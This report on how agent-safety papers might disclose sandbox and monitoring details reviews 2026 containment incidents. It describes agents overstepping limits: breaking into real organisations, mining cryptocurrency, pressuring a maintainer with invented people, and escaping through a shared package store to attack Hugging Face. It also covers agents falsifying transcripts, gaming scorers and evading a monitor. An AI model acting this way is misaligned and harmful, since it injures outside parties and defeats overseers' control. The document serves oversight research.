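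These conferences show that confidential review of research material can be routine. But a badge only rewards authors who share their material, and those who don't can still make the same claims. According to secartifacts, a site on artefact review for security research, a paper built around a proprietary machine-learning model may also struggle to count as complete, and many agent papers would have that problem. cTuning's guidelines for a 2024 computer-architecture conference ask for proxies where data are proprietary. Agent researchers could do something similar by publishing a sandbox's configuration file with placeholders for the addresses and account names.

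### What laboratories already publish

Companies have published a fair amount about their own containment. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes the barrier and some of the main defaults for three products. The chat service runs code in a gVisor container. The coding tool has a sandbox that blocks the network by default, and Anthropic has released the sandbox's source code so that others can audit it. The desktop agent runs code in a virtual machine, and the user's credentials stay outside it. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* has sections on how the company monitors its staff's use of the coding tool and the resulting code changes.

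Some companies have also published figures on their monitoring. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, OpenAI has reported that less than 0.1% of traffic falls outside its monitoring, and Anthropic has reported that its monitors catch over 80% of what they should. Most of these disclosures are about products and internal agents, not experiments in papers. Still, companies with a lot to lose have evidently decided that outsiders can know the type of sandbox, the network default and roughly how much they monitor.

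### Sorting the details by sensitivity

None of these schemes ranks containment details, so a ranking has to combine published practice with judgment. A few sources help identify the more sensitive details. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes sandbox configurations, access controls and rules on outgoing traffic as information-security risks. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, include compromised credentials among seven risks of letting outsiders evaluate a model.

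| Detail | Sensitivity | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Type of isolation | Low | Anthropic publishes it for three products |
| Whether the agent could reach the internet | Low | Judgment; Anthropic publishes a network default for its coding tool |
| Share of runs that people read | Low | Judgment; published monitoring figures are the nearest precedent |
| Full configuration and network rules | High | *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* |
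| Exact software versions | High while in use | Judgment |
| Internal addresses | High while in use | Judgment |
| Alert thresholds and the monitor's instructions | High | Judgment, with some support from a test at Anthropic |
| Unfixed flaws | High until fixed | Frontier Model Forum, on the vulnerabilities of models |
| Working credentials | High | Hurel and colleagues |

The details at the top of the table answer most of the core questions in the fixed list, so controlled disclosure would barely change that core. It would change the additions for high-risk papers, because details such as software versions would go only to reviewers. Even reviewers should not receive credentials, because they can judge an account from its owner, limits and expiry date, and every extra copy of a password is another chance for someone to steal it.

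Versions and addresses also become less sensitive over time. An intruder can't attack a sandbox that a group built for one experiment and deleted before submitting the paper, but if the group runs every experiment on the same platform, the details stay useful to an intruder for as long as the platform exists. Authors who want to withhold a version number could therefore say whether the system still exists, and release the number when it doesn't.

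### How much would readers gain?

No attack on an AI laboratory seems to have been traced to the methods section of a paper. This is only weakly reassuring, since few papers print enough detail to serve as the starting point for an attack, and victims may not learn how an intruder prepared. Most of what an intruder needs is also available elsewhere, because many groups use the same open-source tools and security researchers publish the flaws they find in them. An exact version number mainly saves the intruder time. Vendors are easier to protect, because researchers who find a flaw can tell the vendor first and publish after the vendor fixes it, as security researchers often do.

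An agent may not need a paper to learn about its sandbox. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes an agent that investigated its own sandbox and worked out an employee's full name, the institute's cloud provider and how the institute routed its calls to models. Staff hardened the sandbox after each round, but the agent repeatedly found new ways to recover the same information, so leaving the cloud provider out of a paper would not have hidden it from that agent.

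Monitoring is different because an agent can inspect its sandbox more easily than the program monitoring it from outside. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes a test in which Anthropic had a model rewrite reward hacks (ways to score well without doing the task) that a monitor had caught. The model could read the monitor's reasoning between attempts, and about 40% of the hacks ended up below the severity threshold. Anthropic considers these conditions unrealistically harsh, and publishing a threshold would reveal far less than the monitor's reasoning does. But the test is the best available evidence that information about a monitor can help a model get past it, which is a good reason not to publish alert thresholds.

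### What later models might learn

Published research has already affected a later model at least once. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, which reports that an early version of the model sometimes took on the persona of a deceptive AI from the company's own research. Anthropic thought this was probably because it had trained the model on public transcripts from that research. Extra training largely removed the behaviour.

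The Effective Altruism Forum post *consider keeping your threat models private* discusses an experiment in which Hu and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on synthetic documents asserting that Claude, the company's model, often games its tests. This roughly doubled the rate of such behaviour in the largest model. But the dataset ran to about 112 million words, and most of the change came within the first 40% of it, which is as long as about 200,000 copies of the fuller, 225-word containment account in the invented study. Anthropic's standard later training also cancelled the effect.

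But the experiment measured a tendency, while the concern about containment details is mostly about what a model knows. A model might remember a distinctive fact from far fewer documents, and an agent with internet access could look up a paper during a run without having been trained on it. The post advises keeping discussion public unless a threat is new, hard to think of or especially catastrophic. By that test, reporting that a sandbox was a virtual machine is harmless, but describing what a particular monitor fails to detect might not be.

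OpenAI warns that a model that behaves well only when it believes someone is watching may misbehave wherever it believes nobody is. A paper stating that people read a fifth of the transcripts could encourage that belief, at least in agents on the same platform. The ranking still puts that figure in the low group, because readers need it to interpret a count of zero.

Authors could instead print the details and try to keep them out of training data. One method is to add a canary string, a unique code that marks a document for exclusion. Anthropic decided to put canary strings in the transcripts it releases, according to Willison. However, the strings work only if developers filter for them. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 could both reproduce a well-known one, which suggests that it was in their training data. Google instead filters for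 the text of benchmark questions, which would probably not catch a methods section.

Developers could also filter training data by subject. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes an experiment in which O'Brien and colleagues removed text related to biological hazards before training, and the resulting models did not acquire that knowledge. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes such methods as powerful but expensive and error-prone. Containment details might be harder to filter than biology because they are scattered through papers on every kind of agent. If authors leave these details out of the published paper, they don't have to rely on every developer to filter them.

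### Secrecy and good design

Security engineers have an old objection to withholding details. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should remain safe even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Engineers now apply this idea to systems in general, and consider a design poor if it is safe only while it stays secret. Anthropic's release of its sandbox code fits this view, since outsiders can read the code, find its faults and report them.

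The principle supports most of the ranking. The type of isolation is part of the design and can be public, while a credential is a key and should stay secret. The principle fits monitors less well. A network rule blocks a forbidden connection even if the agent has read the rule, but an agent can evade a monitor more easily if it knows the score above which the monitor raises an alarm. The principle also doesn't help a group that has just discovered a weakness in its sandbox. Publishing the weakness before repairing it would help an intruder, even though the sandbox should never have had it.

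Developers may want far more secrecy than the principle allows. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* predicts that they may be reluctant to show sandbox configurations and network rules even to assessors working in their own offices. This concerns access rather than publication, and the paper reports no known attempt at such an assessment. But if the prediction is right, many companies would also refuse to show these details to a conference panel, and their claims would fall into the restricted tier.

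Their caution has some basis. Hurel and colleagues, whose work Google supported, drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. They list stolen credentials, accidental exposure and access that outlasts the evaluation among the risks of giving outsiders access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) likewise warns that evaluators might misuse or leak details of weak safeguards. A panel that collected several companies' sandbox configurations would be an attractive target. The ban on local copies reduces that danger, as would asking authors for only the details that a particular claim depends on.

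### When secrecy covers weak practice

Critics of controlled disclosure worry less about leaks than about research groups using security as an excuse to withhold details. A group that never read its transcripts, or never tested its network rules, could call its monitoring "security-sensitive" and publish nothing about it, and the groups with the worst practices would be the most tempted to do so.

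Supporters answer that reviewers can challenge a tier. Under the plan by Vishwarupe and colleagues, ordinary reviewers first check whether the authors' reasons fit the kind of claim the paper makes. The confidential panel then looks at the evidence and can decide that it should be public. The ranking is a second protection because it puts the facts that best reveal neglect in the low group. Authors could keep an alert threshold private, but they would still have to print how many transcripts people read and whether anyone tested the network.

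Recent investigations show why limits on redaction need to be explicit. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* reports that when METR and Redwood Research, another research group, investigated an incident at OpenAI in 2026, the terms let the company remove any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the work. The paper proposes narrower rights. A developer could remove sensitive information but not a finding that is merely unfavourable, and the evaluators would state whether any removal affects their conclusions. Researchers who publish agent papers could follow the same rule by marking each omission and giving the reason for it.

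As a last safeguard, a paper would have to make a weaker claim if no outside reviewer had checked the evidence. Suppose a hacking study includes the sentence "The agents could not reach the internet." If a panel has seen the network rules and the test results, the sentence can stay, with a note that the panel checked it. If the researchers won't show anyone the rules and results, the sentence would have to become something like "We configured the sandbox to block the internet, and nobody outside our group has checked it."

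This safeguard has gaps. A paper about an agent that repairs software might make no safety claim and test no dangerous ability, so its authors would never fill in the inventory, even if the agent had open internet access and a real password. When evidence is restricted, reviewers can question the reasons for withholding it and insist on weaker wording, but they can't find out whether the sandbox was effective.

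## The case for testing and inspecting the controls instead

A fixed list and a confidential file both depend on what the authors believe about their own controls. If a research group wrongly thinks its sandbox is offline, the mistake will appear in both the public paper and the reviewers' copy. Some people would therefore prioritize testing the controls and letting outsiders inspect them.

Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 groups believe their sandboxes are offline, and 50 of them are wrong. All of them write "no internet access", so a reader of any one paper faces a 5% chance that the statement is false, however careful the group was. A longer description of the sandbox would not change that. Now suppose each group first tries to reach the internet from inside its sandbox, and the test exposes nine in ten of the faulty ones. Then 45 groups find their mistake, and five of the remaining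 955, or about 0.5%, are still wrong.

### When a form takes the place of a check

People may also mistake a completed form for a check of the controls. An author who has written "virtual machine" under "Isolation" may feel that the matter is settled. A reviewer would probably ask about a blank, but has less reason to ask how anyone knows the answers are correct when all ten questions are filled in.

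The nearest thing to evidence is OpenAI's figure of less than 0.1% for unmonitored traffic. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, the monitors that read its models' reasoning did not run on the cybersecurity tests in which those models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The figure may have been accurate for the traffic it covered, but readers could still have been too reassured by it. Nobody has shown that OpenAI's staff skipped a check because they had a figure to quote, so the case only weakly supports the worry.

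A form can also lead authors to test their controls. The ten-item list requires the result of a connection test, which an honest author can't report without running one. The worry applies mainly to items that require only a description.

### What UK AISI changed in October 2026

As the maker of Inspect, UK AISI had more expertise in sandboxing than most. Its agents nevertheless took sustained action against real people during a cybersecurity test in the summer of 2026. As UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) recounts, the institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and promised three changes before resuming them:

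- tighter controls on internet access
- monitoring of evaluations as they run
- a reassessment of how it designs the evaluations and their environments.

MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports that the monitoring would be able to block unauthorised activity, and that staff would check that each task was correctly designed and solvable. Checking the tasks matters because an agent that can't solve a task by the intended route has a reason to look for another.

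On 1 October UK AISI announced that it had made all three changes, with support from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, and could resume most of its evaluation activity. It called this the first phase of a longer effort. It had also been working toward an independent review by METR.

The institute stopped, repaired its controls and then restarted, the order supporters of testing recommend. But the people who run those controls wrote its October post about them, so by the same reasoning readers should want someone else to confirm it.

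The case also shows that verification can miss problems. UK AISI had given the agents internet access on purpose, and agents exceeded their authority even in correctly configured runs, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. Checking that the settings matched the researchers' intentions would not have revealed a problem in those runs.

### An outer boundary that holds

When evaluators have to loosen some of the controls around an agent, other safeguards have to stay strict. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026), by Lu of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, builds a design around this principle. Lu starts from the observation that an ordinary program doesn't normally change its strategy and try again after failing a test, whereas an agent may replan, switch tools or hand work to another agent within a single run. The test therefore pushes the agent to find some way to reach the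 goal, which may involve leaving the sandbox.

In Lu's design, the sandbox sits inside a second boundary that is enforced separately. Evaluators may relax the inner controls to see what an agent does without them, but the outer boundary must hold. The monitors and the records of the run sit between the two, where no agent can alter them, including agents helping with the evaluation. A simulated outside system can sit there too. If an agent leaves the sandbox, evaluators can watch how it treats the simulated system and let the run continue within agreed limits. They must stop the run if the agent threatens the outer boundary or reaches a limit, or if they can no longer monitor it properly.

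An outer boundary may be misconfigured as easily as an inner one, so Lu adds a verifier, separate from the component that enforces a restriction, to examine evidence of whether the restriction worked. For a rule that blocks the internet, the verifier would check an independently collected record of network traffic to see whether a test connection failed. The evaluators keep the configuration, the evidence and the finding for people to review, and the verifier checks again after any change that might affect the rule.

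Testing the controls is feasible because checking a safety condition is often easier than solving the agent's task. A tester can see that an agent's attempt to connect to the internet failed without understanding how the agent plans to break into a server. Lu accepts that not all safety properties are this easy to check. For example, it seems much harder to determine whether an agent misused access it was supposed to have.

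Lu reports no trial of the design, so the case for it is based on reasoning. The design may also be somewhat less realistic, because a simulated outside system will probably never be as varied as the internet. Evaluators who want both safety and realism would have to show what the simulation leaves out.

### Inspectors inside the company

Embedded assessments would let outsiders do this kind of checking at the companies that build the most capable models. Independent evaluators would get roughly an employee's access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, and would usually work in its offices. Nuclear power, banking and meat production already have on-site inspectors.

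Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model is not enough, because some of the most serious risks may arise while a company is still using the model internally, and many depend as much on the surrounding procedures and controls as on the model. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it is preparing to become an embedded evaluator.

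*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* sets out three areas for assessors to inspect, and two of them cover much the same ground as containment details:

- For monitoring, assessors would ask whether the monitors cover all consequential activity by agents, whether they recognise harmful behaviour that an agent tries to hide, and whether a warning reaches a reviewer in time to prevent harm.
- For security controls and permissions, they would ask how the company decides which agents need a sandbox, whether staff follow that policy, and whether anyone would notice an escape. They would also check that each agent's tools, credentials and computing power match its task.
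- For alignment, they would test whether models deceive people or game their tests at any stage of development.

The best evidence for this approach comes from a pilot in March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's internal monitoring. The monitoring missed subagents (helpers that an agent starts) entirely. METR also found a flaw in how the system labelled traffic, which could leave an agent's activity largely unmonitored, and considered it very hard to spot without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Several weaknesses found in the pilot were previously unknown, so no reporting form could have disclosed them.

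The paper recommends continuous assessment, because developers keep changing their monitoring, which soon makes findings out of date. Assessors would publish detailed reports at least quarterly. A senior employee would be accountable for the developer's response, and serious unresolved concerns would go to the board or a similar body. The developer would then publish which recommendations it planned to adopt.

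### Independence and evidence

Inspection could fail in the same way as a form if the inspector's name reassures people more than the findings justify. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, warns that a poorly built system of outside assessment could do more to protect AI companies than people. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, sets five conditions:

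1. Evaluators are independent. AI companies do not own or govern them or give them other significant business, and no payment depends on what they find. They keep full editorial control.
2. Each company admits several organisations with different expertise, and lets them say where they disagree with one another or with its staff.
3. Evaluators are open about their methods, findings, access and terms. A company may redact only to protect a few interests, such as privacy and security, and only for a limited time.
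4. Companies do not retaliate, for example by suing, when findings are unflattering, and evaluators can count on their funding in such cases.
5. Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, and can talk to staff one to one.

The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell signed the letter, as did the heads of several evaluation organisations, which might gain work from the proposal. But the first and third conditions would restrict evaluators as well as companies.

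The third condition conflicts with one option in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. The paper suggests that contracts could let developers withdraw before the evaluators publish, to ease concerns about their reputations. Developers would be most tempted to withdraw after a bad result, so the published assessments would look better than the full set. Requiring each assessment to be announced when it begins would at least show readers how many were never published.

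Good terms of access still don't guarantee useful results. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to ensure that outside access produces something useful. METR and Redwood Research's investigation at OpenAI in July and August shows why this is difficult. The investigators worked on site, but they couldn't query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts, and in roughly 7% of the transcripts they reviewed, agents had used techniques for falsifying the record of their own actions. There was so much material that the investigators had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Their report is informative largely because it discloses these limits, which readers couldn't have learned from the fact that METR had been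 inside OpenAI.

### The reply from supporters of reporting

Supporters of reporting argue that inspection will reach only a few large developers, while university groups and small companies publish most agent papers. No count of these papers seems to exist, but the claim is plausible because a student with a laptop and a paid account can run an agent experiment. The investigation at OpenAI was planned as two days on site but took six, and its AI-assisted analysis alone cost about $400,000. Few organisations are qualified to do such work, and nobody will embed an evaluator in every university department.

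Inspection also depends on consent. As Cavanaugh and Camilleri explain in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026), UK AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models, so it relies on their goodwill. Governments can also interfere. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), which cites the Telegraph, the Trump administration asked American developers not to give the institute new models before release, but later reversed that decision.

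Companies can also deliver less than they promised. In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give independent evaluators employee-level access. In November the company signed agreements with four assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but judges that the arrangement falls short of the pledge.

Shared infrastructure could help smaller groups benefit from inspection. Lu wants teams with few resources to be able to use an evaluation environment that has already been rigorously assessed, and to check only what differs in their own study. Teams could then name the platform and its last assessment and describe their changes. They would still need to check those changes carefully, because an assessment of the default setup would not cover them. For instance, replacing Inspect's default configuration file can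 turn an offline sandbox into a connected one.

Supporters of reporting also argue that inspectors need an agreed list to inspect against. Cotra, who finds companies' claims too vague to verify, adds that there is no settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Containment is easier to assess, since there is a definite answer to whether a sandbox could reach the internet. But inspectors' reports still can't be compared if they mean different things by "sandboxed". A study by Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, summarised in Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*, found no agreed vocabulary for evaluators' access and no common framework for granting or revoking it.

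UK AISI may help fill this gap. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), it offers to work with developers on best practice that could later inform formal standards, though it doesn't seek to impose requirements. Not all advocates of inspection want it to replace reporting. The AI Evaluator Forum, for example, describes embedded evaluation as a complement to greater public transparency.

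### Reporting the verification

Papers could combine the two approaches by stating who verified each important setting, when, and how. In the invented study, for example, the researchers reported a connection test they had run themselves. They could add its date, have a colleague from outside the project run it, and state whether they changed the network settings afterwards.

Some items on the fixed list don't need testing or inspection, because authors can print the instructions they gave the model. Testing and inspection would be most useful for settings that can differ from what the researchers intended. The network test below follows Lu's example, and the other three are inferences.

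| Setting | Possible test | When to repeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Network access | Try a forbidden connection from inside the sandbox | After any change to the configuration or network rules |
| Credentials | Search the sandbox for passwords and keys | After adding a tool or an account |
| Monitoring | Stage a harmless example of forbidden behaviour and see whether the alarm sounds | After changing the monitor or the model |
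| Stop rule | Halt a trial run and check that nothing it started is still running | After giving the agent new ways to delegate or schedule work |

The date matters most for monitoring. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, so a monitor that worked on last year's model may miss the same behaviour in this year's.

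Readers also need to know who ran the test. Authors who test their own sandbox can catch an accidental connection, but they may overlook a route they never thought of. A colleague from another project may notice what they missed, at little cost. An outside assessor is more independent, though few groups will be able to get one. A standard could accept any of the three and require authors to say which they used, so that a small laboratory could comply without hiring anyone.

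Authors could come to write "verified" without checking. Reporting the test's date, method and result makes this harder, because an author who writes "the sandbox was offline" may be honestly mistaken, but would have to invent the details of a test that never happened. If authors keep the record of the test, a reviewer or inspector can also examine it later.

The two camps would still disagree about where to spend limited time. A small group can test a network connection in minutes, so it has little reason to refine its description of the network first. Large developers face a harder choice because a full inspection would take staff and evaluators away from other safety work. METR's three weeks at Anthropic covered only part of the company's monitoring.

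## Would fuller reporting have exposed the 2026 containment failures?

A methods section can expose a containment failure only if its authors know the true state of their controls, that state would worry a reader, and someone who can act reads the section in time. None of the four cases below met all three conditions, though the reasons differed.

| Case | What the researchers intended | What was true | Who noticed, and when | Public disclosure |
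|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | Agents stay in a training sandbox | Agents sent traffic to outside machines | A cloud firewall; undated | 31 December 2025 |
| Anthropic and Irregular | No internet access | Open internet access | Anthropic, searching old transcripts in July and August 2026 | 30 July and 9 September 2026 |
| UK AISI | Open internet access | Open internet access | Security staff, 28 July 2026 | 4 August 2026 |
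| OpenAI | Software packages from an internal store, no direct internet access | Agents reached the internet through the store | Staff and monitoring tools, from late May to 19 July 2026 | 21 July 2026 |

### A warning inside a research paper

ROME is a language model that researchers at the Chinese technology company Alibaba trained to work as an agent. Their paper, *Let It Flow*, is mostly about training software, but a passage on safety describes cloud firewall alerts about traffic leaving the training servers. The team first suspected an ordinary fault or an outside intruder, then found that the alerts coincided with episodes in which ROME was running code. It had opened a connection to an outside machine and used some of the company's processors to mine cryptocurrency, although no task had called for either.

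Before the alarm, the researchers would have described their sandbox as sound. Afterwards they published what had happened, which was more than a reporting guideline would have required at the time. The paper came too late to help their own experiment, so its value depended on whether other laboratories read it.

The ROME incident seems to have been easy to overlook. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, collected publicly documented incidents from January 2025 to 26 September 2026 and searched preprints as well as company reports. The table of 22 incidents doesn't include ROME, which appears to meet the criteria. If someone looking for such events can miss one in a long paper about something else, a busy security team probably will too. A standard heading for out-of-scope actions would at least have made the passage easier to find.

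### A false belief that the agents were offline

The security company Irregular built hacking exercises for Anthropic in which a model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional company's network. Anthropic told the models in the prompt that they had no internet access. A misconfiguration had left the machines connected, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

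In one exercise the fictional company shared its name with a real one. Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the real company's systems in four runs and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran. An unreleased research model failed to reach its intended target, looked for alternatives online and broke into a third organisation's application. It stopped when it concluded that this new target was real.

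An honest author would have mistakenly written "The agents had no internet access", and no reader would have worried. Nobody could have relied on the victims to raise the alarm either, because the first two organisations Anthropic reached hadn't noticed anything. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) suggests that the false statement in the prompt may also have affected the experiment by leading the models to question whether the systems they found were real.

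A fixed list could have helped more in this case than in the other three, because the list requires the result of a connection test. Anthropic concluded that checking every route to the internet beforehand would have helped reveal the problem sooner. But the test has to come before the first run, because researchers who fill in the list while writing up would discover the open connection after the damage.

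Even a late test might have protected later runs. The earliest known incident at Anthropic dates from January 2026 and the next from April. If the same fault caused both, a test done for a January write-up would have given the companies time to close the connection before April. Other developers might have benefited too, because Bouke's table includes Irregular evaluations in which Google's Gemini and Meta's Muse Spark reached real systems.

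A truthful answer about monitoring would have revealed more than the answer about the network. Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but it generally ran automated reviews afterwards on only a sample of transcripts. It admits that its security work before July had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". An author could have known and reported this, and a reader might then have asked who would notice if a model with its hacking safeguards off reached a real company.

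OpenAI's disclosure of its own incident on 21 July led Anthropic to discover the failure. On 23 July, Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations and began searching 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. By the next day it had found three incidents, in six runs. It notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July and disclosed the incidents publicly on 30 July.

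The search relied on AI agents and missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff came across these transcripts in August while gathering material for METR. The transcripts contained a fourth incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. Anthropic found no other case of similar severity, leaving a total of four incidents in seven runs.

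The July count was probably right for the transcripts that Anthropic searched. But to choose those transcripts, Anthropic had to know which runs could have reached the internet, and it was searching because it had made mistakes about internet access.

Automated screening can fail too. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run, and they missed the Mythos 5 incident because they, like the model, accepted the argument that it was in a simulation. An author who used such a monitor could have truthfully reported that it flagged nothing.

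Anthropic also changed its mind about why the models had acted this way. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, since the models had described the real internet as a simulation. By September it thought it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run and made it clearer that the systems were real, the model mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

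The facts in the July post, such as the open connection and the wording of the prompt, needed no such correction. This supports a list that separates what the agents could reach and what they did from why they did it, so that authors can publish the facts first.

### Access opened on purpose

UK AISI deliberately left internet access open, so it knew what its agents could reach. It ran one hacking challenge 122 times with seven models on two simulated networks. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 out-of-scope actions against real people and organisations, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented several people to press a maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, but judged that in several cases harm was only narrowly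 avoided because people were vigilant.

The actions took place between 25 and 28 July. On the 28th, security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system, and within about an hour they had ended every run and isolated the machines. They had been watching the institute's general network traffic, since nobody had built monitoring for this evaluation.

The week before, the authors could truthfully have written in their methods section: "The agents had open internet access. We switched off the developers' hacking classifiers. Nobody watched the runs live, and we did not tell the agents what they must not do online."

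A description of the open internet access and disabled classifiers might not have alarmed reviewers at the time, though it looks bad now. UK AISI describes both as common practice in testing the most capable models. It had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. Reviewers from the same field would probably have agreed with it. The lack of instructions limiting the agents' behaviour online would also have seemed ordinary, because the institute had not thought such instructions necessary for models with alignment training. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, reports that the institute's technical report now lists their absence among five possible contributing factors.

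The authors would not have known about one problem, a mistake the institute made in the task prompt for some runs. It led the agent to treat the challenge as unsolvable within the task's scope. The mistake doesn't explain every case, since some agents had the instructions they needed and still went out of scope.

A paper about these runs would have appeared months after them, so nobody could have read it in time. The same containment details would have been more useful on a form that a colleague had to read before the experiment began. The institute later changed its controls, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that open access is no longer standard in the institute's cyber tests. These changes show how quickly the field's idea of an acceptable setting moved once the results were known.

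### A restricted path that failed

OpenAI's agents were supposed to have no direct route to the internet. When they needed a software package, they fetched it from an internal store that OpenAI ran so containers would not have to contact public sites. All the agents used the same store, and many shared one credential for it.

In May 2026, during training, agents began leaving each other notes in the store. On 8 May, an agent whose task depended on files it could not reach made the first known attempt to use the store to get out. The attempt failed, but by 26 May others had succeeded. OpenAI later reconstructed the warnings.

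| Date | What people noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board, and instances of forbidden internet access | Agents went on using the store |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool reported scanning of the internal network, which responders traced to a hacking evaluation called ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that the evaluation need not stop |
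| 5 July | After the store failed, responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it | OpenAI took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and changed the controls; cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered a security incident | OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the incident had affected its data |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool reported unusual account activity inside OpenAI | OpenAI stopped the active ExploitGym runs |
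| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored | The two companies compared evidence and linked the incidents |

The attack on Hugging Face took place between 11 and 13 July, after three warnings. The alert on 19 July concerned agents that had attacked OpenAI's own systems, not the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI made the incident public on 21 July.

At the beginning of May, an honest author would have written that the agents had no direct internet access and got packages from an internal store. This description would have been accurate and sounded careful. The invented program-repair study used the same arrangement.

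A connection test would not have helped much. On 9 July, OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent's direct attempt to reach the internet, but the agent then got out through the store. Testers who tried a few forbidden addresses from inside the sandbox would have been blocked too, and would have reported that the sandbox was sealed.

The question about contact between runs comes closer to exposing the failures. METR and Redwood Research found that agents could leave messages with only the minimal permissions needed to install packages, and METR understands that the software was not designed to keep its users' activity separate. Researchers running the agents might have written "the agents could not write to the store" in good faith, but they would probably have found the channel if they had tried to pass a note from one sandbox to another. UK AISI's case also suggests that the question would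 help, because an agent there left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used.

After 26 May, some people at OpenAI knew that agents had reached the internet, and by 5 July its incident responders knew that the store had been under hostile control. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not yet grasp the significance of the message board. Someone writing a paper on ExploitGym could easily have known even less. Authors following a reporting guideline can disclose what they know, but in a large company another team may have the relevant information.

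A paper could not have been published in time to prevent the attack on Hugging Face either. The first sighting, in late May, came less than seven weeks before the attack began, and the 5 July alert came six days before it. OpenAI acknowledges that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. That response would have had to come from staff who could stop the runs.

The independent account shows how much they missed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 joined the attack. Agents recognised that the attack was outside the scope of their tasks but took part anyway. The investigators did not examine the warnings in May, the later attack on OpenAI's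 own systems or OpenAI's handling of the incident, so most of the timeline above relies on the company's own account.

The two accounts also differ on what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI describes them as looking for solutions to their tasks, while METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) treats this disagreement as a reason to record separately whether an agent acquired an answer, whether it gamed the scorer, and whether it broke through a boundary.

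They also argue that an agent's transcript cannot prove that the boundary held, because an agent that breaks out may alter the record. OpenAI reports that the tampering it observed did not change the logs its graders and monitors read. However, METR found small falsifications in some transcripts it reviewed. The two organizations may be describing different records, but either way a paper should specify whether its evidence comes from the agent's transcript or from a separate log of network traffic. Angulo and colleagues would let authors enter "unknown" in such a field, which would have been a better answer for OpenAI in May than a confident "no".

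### Why 8% and 0.004% are not comparable rates

At UK AISI, agents went out of scope in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. Anthropic's first review found incidents in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about 0.004%. The first share is roughly 1,900 times the second, but this doesn't show that UK AISI's agents were that much more likely to misbehave.

Bouke writes the chance of an escape as *e* = *a* × *b*, where *a* is the chance that an agent attempts something out of scope and *b* is the chance that the environment lets the attempt take effect. UK AISI's agents had open internet access in every run, so little prevented an attempt from reaching the outside world. Anthropic has said that Claude could have obtained access in its 141,006 runs, but not how many were actually connected. The affected share of connected runs would be 0.01% if 60,000 had a live connection, but 1% if only 600 did.

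The two organisations also counted different events. Anthropic counted cases in which a model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems, whereas UK AISI counted any distinct action beyond the scope of the test, including failed attempts. Some of UK AISI's ten runs would not have met Anthropic's definition, since the most serious of the attempts did fail.

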